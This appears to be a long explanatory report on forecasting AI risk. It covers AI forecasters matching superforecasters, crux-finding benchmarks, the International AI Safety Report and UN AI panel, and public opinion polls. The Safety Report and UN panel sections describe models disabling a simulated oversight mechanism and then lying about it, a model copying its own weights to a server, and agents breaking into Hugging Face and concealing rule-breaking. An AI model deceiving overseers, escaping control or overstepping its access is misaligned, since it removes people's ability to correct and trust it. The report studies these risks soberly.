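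Accurate forecasts of the speed of AI progress also don't show that a forecaster is right about its danger. Most of LEAP's superforecasters (70%) and experts (58%) expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, in the same survey in which they raised their forecasts of its importance. Worried readers can reply that speed matters because it leaves less time for safety work, and LEAP's figures can be used to estimate how much it matters. Its median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who accepts both numbers and is persuaded by Todd's review to raise the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50% should raise their estimate of the overall risk from 3.6% to 6%. That increase is substantial, but it would still leave a typical sceptic far below the concerned group's 20% in the adversarial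 collaboration.

Onlookers often defer to superforecasters on AI because of their success in forecasting elections and wars. Superforecasters' poor record on AI itself weakens this argument for the sceptical side. But that record concerns the pace of AI, and in the 2022 tournament people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no connection with their estimates of existential risk.

### AI systems catch up with the best human forecasters

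All the forecasters so far have been people, many of whom already had a stake in the argument. AI systems have recently become good enough at forecasting that they could be another source of judgment.

The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems on ForecastBench, which asks for probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers. "Dataset" questions come automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting sites such as Metaculus. In the autumn of 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model.

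By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Scores for systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

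If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The data therefore give little reason to think they differ, but "indistinguishable" does not mean "equal", because noisy data can hide a real difference. The institute notes that its superforecasters last answered in 2024, and that it has to compare them with today's models by a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

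Good Judgment objected strongly, though it has a commercial interest in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients. *Not So Fast*, its response, argues that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also argues that many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really data questions. Finally, it questions whether the systems are forecasting at all, since one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

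Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August reliably beat the market price it had been given. This result corrects for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would seem to beat the market by luck alone at the usual 5% threshold. The two that came closest were one of Cassi's AI systems and the superforecasters' median. Matching the market is a respectable standard for forecasts of elections and interest rates, but there is no trustworthy price to copy for the chance of extinction by 2100.

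Metaculus avoids the stale comparison by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots each season. In the table, a score of zero means the best bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
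| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was tiny. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart almost every time. In the spring, Metaculus reported a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score, which includes zero. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, because most of them were much worse than the top ten.

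In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) says he thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't. He has an interest because he works with an AI forecasting company whose system came third in Metaculus's spring tournament, but the standings are public. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer tournament, including first.

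### Could an AI forecaster referee?

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to produce a forecast, whereas an AI system can now answer almost any question immediately for very little money.

For the dispute about AI risk, the main advantage of an AI forecasting system is the number of questions it can answer. The adversarial collaboration considered only 33 questions, each separately. An AI system could forecast thousands of combinations of events and do so again after every major release. It would have no personal ties to either camp and no reputation to protect. Researchers could also check its accuracy on thousands of ordinary questions before asking it about AI.

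That record might not carry over to the questions that matter, because cruxes depend on conditional forecasts. AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and they didn't seem to take the "if" fully into account. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting. The institute is working on a better test.

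A perfect conditional forecast can also mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would do. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI accident that reveals how dangerous current systems are. Governments pass a strict safety law 80% of the time after such an accident and 10% of the time without one. The law halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases.

| Risk of catastrophe | Without the law | With the law |
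|---|---|---|
| If the accident happens | 10% | 5% |
| If it doesn't | 1% | 0.5% |
| All cases together | 1.5% | 3.5% |

In two-thirds of the futures with a law, the accident has shown that AI is dangerous, so the overall risk is higher in futures with the law than in those without it. A forecaster who says "3.5% if the law passes and 1.5% if it doesn't" is right. But a government that mistook this difference for the law's effect would reject a measure that halves the risk.

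This is not a flaw in a crux, which is meant to capture what an event would reveal, but when forecasts are used to choose policies, someone has to ask about the accident separately. Alexander notes that an AI system could do this for ten such background factors at once, which would mean 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask of people. It would still fail if nobody thought to include the factor that mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure how well AI systems answer causal questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, so the questions have known answers. It is uncertain whether skill at predicting a game is good evidence of skill at predicting governments.

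Like people, AI systems have underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Some of the experts he spoke to don't think the forecasters have a problem. But Todd's list contains several misses in the same direction. An otherwise fair referee that underestimates progress would tend to favour the side that expects less of it.

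If AI systems are used to help settle disputes about AI risk, their developers' interests could bias the forecasts. xAI and Google DeepMind have systems near the top of ForecastBench, and specialist forecasting firms often build on the large companies' models. These companies might gain from forecasts that the risk is small or, as some critics said of Anthropic and Mythos, from making AI sound fearsomely powerful. Extinction forecasts can't be scored, so a bias in them could go undetected even if the model has a good record on interest rates. Comparing models from rival companies would expose a bias peculiar to one of them, but not a bias they all picked up from similar training data, which includes the writings of both camps.

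### Can AI find the cruxes?

An AI system whose probabilities nobody trusts might still help by suggesting which questions the two sides should watch. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this ability by researchers at the University of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. They gave eight language models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with recent news. For each question, the model had to propose a crux, a smaller question whose answer would arrive within a 30-day window and shift beliefs about the larger one. For a question about whether the United States will enter a recession, "Will investment in AI data centres fall in the next six months?" is a reasonable crux, while "Will the economy show signs of weakness?" is too vague.

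Another AI system then worked out when each crux had resolved, and Dai and colleagues compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before and after. Like the adversarial collaboration, they scored the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they used real price movements instead of people's guesses about their own reactions.

The best model averaged 0.016 bits, which is the information in a price move from 50% to about 57%. Prices also move for other reasons, so the researchers picked moments at random to calculate a baseline, which was 0.007 bits, or a move from 50% to about 55%. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, beat the baseline only narrowly, and the others were indistinguishable from it. However, more capable models did better, and stronger models have since succeeded all three.

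*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will disagree about. The researchers had models forecast each of 15 Metaculus questions 30 times and each of 59 college basketball games nine times. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find which factual assumptions differed, then checked these against the cruxes a model had named beforehand.

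The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the cruxes had been shuffled between them at random. This means the lists covered systematically different things, not that random guesses would have been better. Before one game, for example, one crux the model named was whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed over facts such as how often one team had forced turnovers in an earlier game. For the Metaculus questions, the forecasts could also draw on web searches that the model naming the cruxes hadn't seen. In the basketball test, that model was given all the scouting reports behind the forecasts and still did badly.

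Extracting the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but missed many of them. Reber and colleagues conclude that for important decisions there is no substitute for comparing many forecasts. Most of their forecasts came from small, cheap models, and every disagreement was between attempts by the same model, so the study can't show how well AI would find the cruxes between human sceptics and worried experts. The 2023 adversarial collaboration could provide a better test. Its participants recorded their arguments and estimated how much each crux would shift their views, so researchers could have an AI system compare the arguments and check whether it finds the same cruxes.

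## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

To find out what scientists think, governments usually ask a group of experts to review the research rather than hold a forecasting tournament. The experts write down what is well established, where specialists disagree and what nobody knows yet. The best-known group of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988. AI now has two such groups, the team that writes the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations panel that started work in 2026.

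### Who writes the Safety Report

Governments asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Britain, the host, commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report.

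The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) let Bengio, as chair, appoint the writers and senior advisers and give him the final say on scope and wording. Each country at the summit can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the nominees can't agree, Bengio decides, and anyone who still objects can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording the objection. The government wrote these rules for the first edition. According to its public log, it has since updated the list of nominees but not the rules.

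Many nominees work for their governments. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes Canada's chief science adviser and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, though Japan chose Sony's chief technology officer.

The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. According to the report, outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The nominees, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft, and the writers used the comments they thought appropriate. The report makes no policy recommendations.

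People with very different views on catastrophic risk contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Kapoor was one of the writers. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers, as was Dietterich, who had declined to take the AI Impacts survey. Lifland of the AI 2027 team was an informal reviewer.

### "Some experts" and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts call it implausible because they think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think even human extinction is plausible.

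The edition also explains what the two sides disagree about. For people to lose control, AI would need the ability to undermine their control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts make different predictions about all three.

Bengio and colleagues are much firmer about the AI systems of the time. They write that these systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about it. In another, a model copied to a new server what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers it learned in training). But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computers in the real world.

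A sceptic can accept all these results and reply that the researchers set the models up to misbehave. Experiments on training partly address this objection. In one, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. This shows how training can accidentally produce a goal that nobody intended, although a goal of reaching one place in a game is very different from a goal of escaping human control.

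The report also lists gaps in the evidence. Researchers have few detailed accounts of how loss of control would unfold, and it is hard to say how capable a model should be before governments require precautions. Bengio and colleagues also admit that the evidence on future systems comes largely from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Critics can fairly say that summarising limited evidence doesn't add to it. But newcomers can learn from the summary which facts both sides accept, which many public arguments about AI never establish.

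The International AI Safety Report is much less helpful about how many experts hold each view. "Some experts" could mean one in twenty or half the field, and the summary of the section on loss of control gives no probability. The same edition includes numerical forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute, so the team doesn't object to numbers in general. It could ask its contributors about loss of control in anonymous rounds, as the 2025 Delphi study did, and publish the spread of answers.

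### What climate scientists mean by "likely"

The UK government said the principles behind the International AI Safety Report drew on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC. Under these principles, writers should say where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, but the principles don't include the IPCC's fixed vocabulary for expressing uncertainty.

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, from very low to very high. When they have enough evidence to estimate a probability, they express it in terms with set meanings.

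| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

Fixed terms let readers follow a question from one edition to the next. In 2001, the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007 it raised this to very likely, and in 2013 it judged it extremely likely (at least 95%) that human influence was the main cause of warming since the middle of the 20th century.

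The probability terms would be too broad to be useful for AI catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median estimate ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%. Both groups could agree that catastrophe by 2100 is "unlikely", and a reader would learn almost nothing about their dispute. "Exceptionally unlikely" would cover every estimate from 1% down to the most extreme sceptic's 0.0001%, a ten-thousandfold range.

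The confidence scale suits the problem better. An IPCC author would probably describe the evidence on severe loss of control as limited and the agreement as low, and so have low confidence in any estimate of its likelihood. That wording conveys to policymakers that the evidence is weak without implying that the danger is small, which is close to the distinction Lohn wants experts to make.

Bengio and colleagues avoid false precision by not using set terms, which also lets people who would never agree on a number work on the same text. But nobody will be able to score the text later or use it to track opinion. If the next edition again reports that views vary greatly, readers won't know whether the share of sceptics has fallen from 80% to 20%.

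Some assessments of nearer-term questions already use standard terms for confidence. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites a British government assessment, made with 95% to 100% confidence, that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027.

### Keeping up with the field

The first full edition appeared in January 2025, when models that reason step by step were new and their importance was unclear. By October, Bengio and colleagues described these models as "background infrastructure" that millions of people used every day. They began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities in October, and the second covered safeguards in November.

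Even so, the 2026 edition was soon out of date. It used research published before December 2025, and one of its headings reads "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". It said that researchers had seen AI systems make rudimentary attempts to undermine oversight in laboratories, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The edition's account of the three conditions required for loss of control has lasted better than its description of what AI could do. The UN panel used the same conditions to analyse the attack two months after it happened.

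### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Minkara, its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. According to its first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement in a way that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

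That preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It covers many subjects that have little to do with catastrophe, including education, jobs, human rights and child safety. The 2026 Safety Report had narrowed its focus to risks from the most advanced AI, partly so that the two would complement each other.

The panel warns that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous AI under control are lacking. At the launch, Bengio went further and said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Even someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can agree with his statement, because a 99.9% chance of safety isn't a guarantee.

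The panel also publishes briefs on urgent subjects. The first, on the Hugging Face attack, appeared on 21 September as an "advance unedited version". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, gives two readings of the attack. The simpler reading is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can give agents goals nobody chose, and that the agents may then break safety rules on purpose and cover it up. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it says this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable.

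In the press release, Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". A change of definition explains part of experts' apparent shift from "not yet" in the February edition to "it has happened" seven months later. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop the agents at Hugging Face. The attack is still important new evidence, because it weakens the objection that such behaviour only appears in contrived experiments.

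### Who chooses, and who gets to disagree

The Safety Report and the UN panel aren't independent, so any agreement between them is less convincing than agreement between two independent assessments would be. Bengio leads both. Three UN panel members also have ties to the Safety Report: Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to it, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2025. A sceptic could reasonably object that someone so worried about AI has the final say on how the Safety Report describes other people's doubts. The range of contributors partly answers this objection, since Narayanan or Dietterich could complain publicly if the text misrepresented them, although neither can overrule the chair.

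Critics also complain that consensus wording hides minority views. The UN panel's members affirm only "broad" agreement with its findings, without having to endorse every point, so readers can't tell who doubted what. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing notes of dissent and letting a separate advisory council change the wording by a two-thirds vote. Notes of dissent would help readers see the reasons behind a minority view. The vote, which was meant to win political support, would be riskier because it could let a council majority overrule the scientists.

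Neutral wording can also favour one side unintentionally. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. The panel writes elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, and that a few companies and countries control the most capable AI. But lawmakers are more likely to copy a definition than a sentence on page 38, and Salvaggio expects the definition to influence policy for years.

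### Governments that stay out

The United States had a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel in July 2025 but isn't among the 29 countries listed in the 2026 edition. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). American opposition matters more than one vote suggests because, by the UN panel's account, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

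Both bodies still draw on American expertise. Two Americans sit on the UN panel in a personal capacity, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the Safety Report. But neither body has a commitment from the US government, which has more influence over those companies than any other government.

The IPCC gets such commitments by having governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and lets each government push for weaker wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. Governments don't have to approve the Safety Report's wording, so its writers have more freedom, but governments are less committed to what it says. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says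 that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

### Have the reports changed anything?

Governments receive the reports. Nominees to the Safety Report are supposed to promote its findings at home, and the UN published its preliminary report in time for the Geneva talks. It is harder to tell whether anyone acted differently as a result. In 2025, when the first edition of the Safety Report came out, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI, and a few jurisdictions began to turn such practices into law. Bengio and colleagues report this but do not credit the Safety Report. Some of the frameworks already existed, and the companies had other reasons to write them. Some of the biggest decisions of 2026, such as the restrictions on Anthropic's models and Amodei's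 call for a slower pace, also had other visible causes.

The Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks bad policy and waiting for proof risks harm. The UN panel uses the same phrase, but Bengio leads both, so this is little evidence that the idea has persuaded anyone else.

The specialists who worked on the 2026 edition, such as Kapoor and Lifland, still disagree about how fast AI will change the world. That isn't surprising, since a summary of published research contains little that is new to them.

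Any effect would more likely show up among officials. Researchers could test for this by asking a few hundred officials how likely they think loss of control is and which precautions they would support, giving a random half of them the report, and asking everyone again a month later. A report meant to inform policy would count as a success if it brought officials' views on precautions closer together, even if their estimates of the risk stayed as far apart as before.

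## Asking and informing the public

Everyone will have to live with what officials decide after reading the Safety Report. LEAP's surveys show how the public's expectations differ from those of experts and superforecasters. The table's first row comes from the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, and the other rows come from the previous survey.

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
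|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Year by which AI will probably complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Expect a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
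| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |

(The first two rows give medians, and the rest give the share of each group.)

Experts think a major AI disaster is much more likely than the public does, yet a larger share of them expect AI to be good for the country. These answers are compatible, partly because the disaster in the question is small compared with everything else AI might do. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of what the US economy produces in a year. Cars kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, and few people think the country would be better off without them. An expert can expect at least one such AI disaster by 2050 and still think AI will do far more good than harm.

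The public also expects less from the technology. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in the spring how AI compares with professionals at various kinds of work. For creating software, 34% said AI was already better than people, and 37% said it would be in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. People who expect so little improvement have less reason to expect either a huge accident or a wave of new medicines.

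Many of the harms that people fear most, such as the loss of jobs and privacy, would also never count as a major event in LEAP's sense, because they could continue for decades without a single event that kills 50 people. In the same YouGov survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 57% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 54% about privacy, compared with 18% about the end of the human race. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

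Experts share some of these worries. Two-thirds of experts and the same share of the public expect relationships to suffer, but experts also expect more benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 58.3% of experts think AI will make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public.

### What a national poll can show

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 Americans by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The poll took place in late September 2026, two weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

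This is good evidence of how American adults would answer the question, because AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling and other pollsters got similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in May.

The result is much weaker evidence of what worries people. One man told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job as a truck driver to self-driving trucks, while Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Both could choose "too fast". About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, but respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

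Political loyalty may also affect the answers. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Around the start of June, YouGov had found a much smaller gap, 71% to 66%. Between the two polls, President Trump came out against a slowdown. Some Republicans may have followed his lead, but differences in the pollsters' methods could also explain the wider gap.

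Small changes in wording matter even more for questions about extinction. When YouGov asked people how worried they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 45% were very or somewhat concerned. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It is easier to worry that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure", which 18% chose. Leaving out those respondents raises YouGov's figure to 54%, so the "not sure" option explains less than half of the gap. The attack on Hugging Face may explain some of the rest, since Quinnipiac's poll came out after it, in September.

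Asking a question in the same words over several years avoids this problem. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults in spring 2023, 46% were concerned about the end of the human race. The share was 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again in November, and 45% in April 2026. Pew has asked since 2021 how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the next summer. It was 50% in June 2025, before GPT-5, and 52% in June 2026, after Mythos.

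So the press's swing between dismissal and alarm barely shows in either series, though a dip that reversed within the year wouldn't appear. Gallup (2026), however, reports that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes.

Polls can also make a belief look more important to people than it is. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Perhaps people who gave that answer don't quite mean it, or the danger seems too remote to affect their vote. They may also see nobody to vote for on AI, since 39% of adults in AP-NORC's poll trusted neither party to handle it well.

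### An hour at Harvard

Most poll respondents have never heard the arguments about AI risk at any length. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for the most alarming view. After the talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

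*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the audience's views before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both anonymous surveys. Respondents picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies could carry on largely unimpeded.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
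|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing at all about it before.)

The average answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median moved from the 40% to 60% range into the 60% to 80% range, but with ranges this wide, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by what looks like 20 points.

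Chance is a poor explanation for the rise. All nine of the people with a little familiarity who changed their answer raised it, which would happen only once in 512 times if raising and lowering were equally likely. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answer, too few to show that experts became less worried.

It is much harder to tell whether the newcomers learned something or just went along with a confident speaker. The table fits both explanations, because either way newcomers should change their views more than people who had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. Newcomers have more to learn, but they also have less knowledge to weigh against what they hear, which could make them more suggestible.

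The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard surprising arguments might say they had known little before, while someone who was unmoved might say they had already heard the arguments. This could create some of the pattern by itself.

Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Soares and Kestin, who wrote the study, interpret the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker could produce the same link without teaching the audience much, and someone who had learned how widely specialists disagree might reasonably have left less confident. The study had no control group, and Soares and Kestin acknowledge that the audience may have felt pressure to report a higher risk.

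A better test would send half the audience, chosen at random, to hear a sceptic such as Narayanan. If newcomers in that half became less worried by about the same amount, the result would depend mostly on the speaker. Organisers could also ask people to state the best argument on each side, and survey them again three months later to see whether the change lasted.

A balanced briefing should give both sides equal time and show the spread of expert estimates, because an audience that hears one worried expert and one sceptic may conclude that the field is evenly split. Each side should also be able to correct the other's description of its case. The adversarial collaboration suggests that this is feasible, since its participants could describe their opponents' arguments accurately.

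### Letting people deliberate

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to study an issue. Organisers recruit a random sample, survey it, and provide briefing material with arguments on several sides. Participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, then take the survey again. A citizens' assembly is similar but usually meets for longer and writes recommendations.

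In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 more from Colorado to consider proposals from a Colorado law about algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. The law suits deliberation because few voters know it exists, so an ordinary poll about its details would mostly collect guesses. But it doesn't cover chatbots or other generative AI, so the exercise can't show what people would conclude about catastrophic risk.

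Unlike the Harvard study, the lab compared its participants with control groups. Control groups are especially useful in studies of opinion on AI, because the news can change opinions during a study. Suppose support for licensing AI companies rises from 50% to 62% among people who deliberate, and from 50% to 55% in a control group that only reads the news. Deliberation then accounts for 7 of the 12 points.

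The samples were small, so the margin of error for a single percentage is about 7 points with 202 people and about 14 with 52. Changes of mind are easier to detect because the same people answer twice, but 52 people are too few to measure opinion in Colorado precisely.

Other deliberative polls have made participants more optimistic about AI, while the Harvard audience became more worried. These results could both be right, since they concerned different subjects. Informing the public about AI does not necessarily push opinion in one particular direction.

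The influence of public deliberation depends largely on whether anyone with power has agreed to listen. Colorado had already passed its law in 2024, so the Stanford participants could at most affect how legislators revised it or whether other states copied it. Ireland's parliament set up a citizens' assembly to consider abortion among other subjects, and a referendum changed the constitution in 2018. AI policy can also change too quickly for public deliberation. The US government imposed and withdrew its licence requirement for Anthropic's models within 18 days, probably less time than it takes to recruit an assembly.

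### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The argument for giving the public the final say is that the size of a risk and its acceptability are separate questions. Expertise in neural networks may help someone judge how likely a catastrophe is, but it gives them no special authority to decide how many new medicines would justify a 1% chance of one. The people who would bear the risk have a better claim to decide that, and many of them don't want to leave it to the industry. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

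A decision about values can sometimes settle what to do while the facts are in dispute. The adversarial collaboration ended with median estimates of 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned. The table shows what three imaginary voters would want if slowing AI down reduced the risk.

| Highest risk of catastrophe the voter would accept | If the sceptics' estimate is right | If the concerned group's estimate is right |
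|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Slow down | Slow down |
| 1% | Go ahead | Slow down |
| 25% | Go ahead | Go ahead |

Only voters in the middle row need to know which side is right. If most of the public were in the top row, a government could act on their wishes without waiting for the experts to agree, though a few sceptics put the risk below even 0.01%.

Polls hint that many people would accept some delay. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked directly about the pace, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted to slow down. But the 86% agreed to a delay of unspecified length, and some might change their minds if it meant waiting ten more years for a cancer drug.

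On the other side of the argument, the fact that 27% of voters expect a catastrophe doesn't make one more likely. Members of the public who answered the 2022 tournament's questions were also far less accurate than its participants. People's preferences depend on such forecasts too. Someone who thinks AI will hardly improve in ten years will see little to lose by slowing it down, and might answer differently if they expected the benefits most experts expect. A national vote also leaves out foreigners and future generations, who would share the risk.

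Leaving the facts to experts still requires value judgments, such as whether the collapse of democracy counts as a catastrophe. Experts' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe also differ by a factor of more than 100, so a government that wants to defer to experts has to choose which ones.

Americans seem willing to share the decision about how advanced AI develops. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should make it, adults put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of AI companies. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so its choice of questions calls for some caution.

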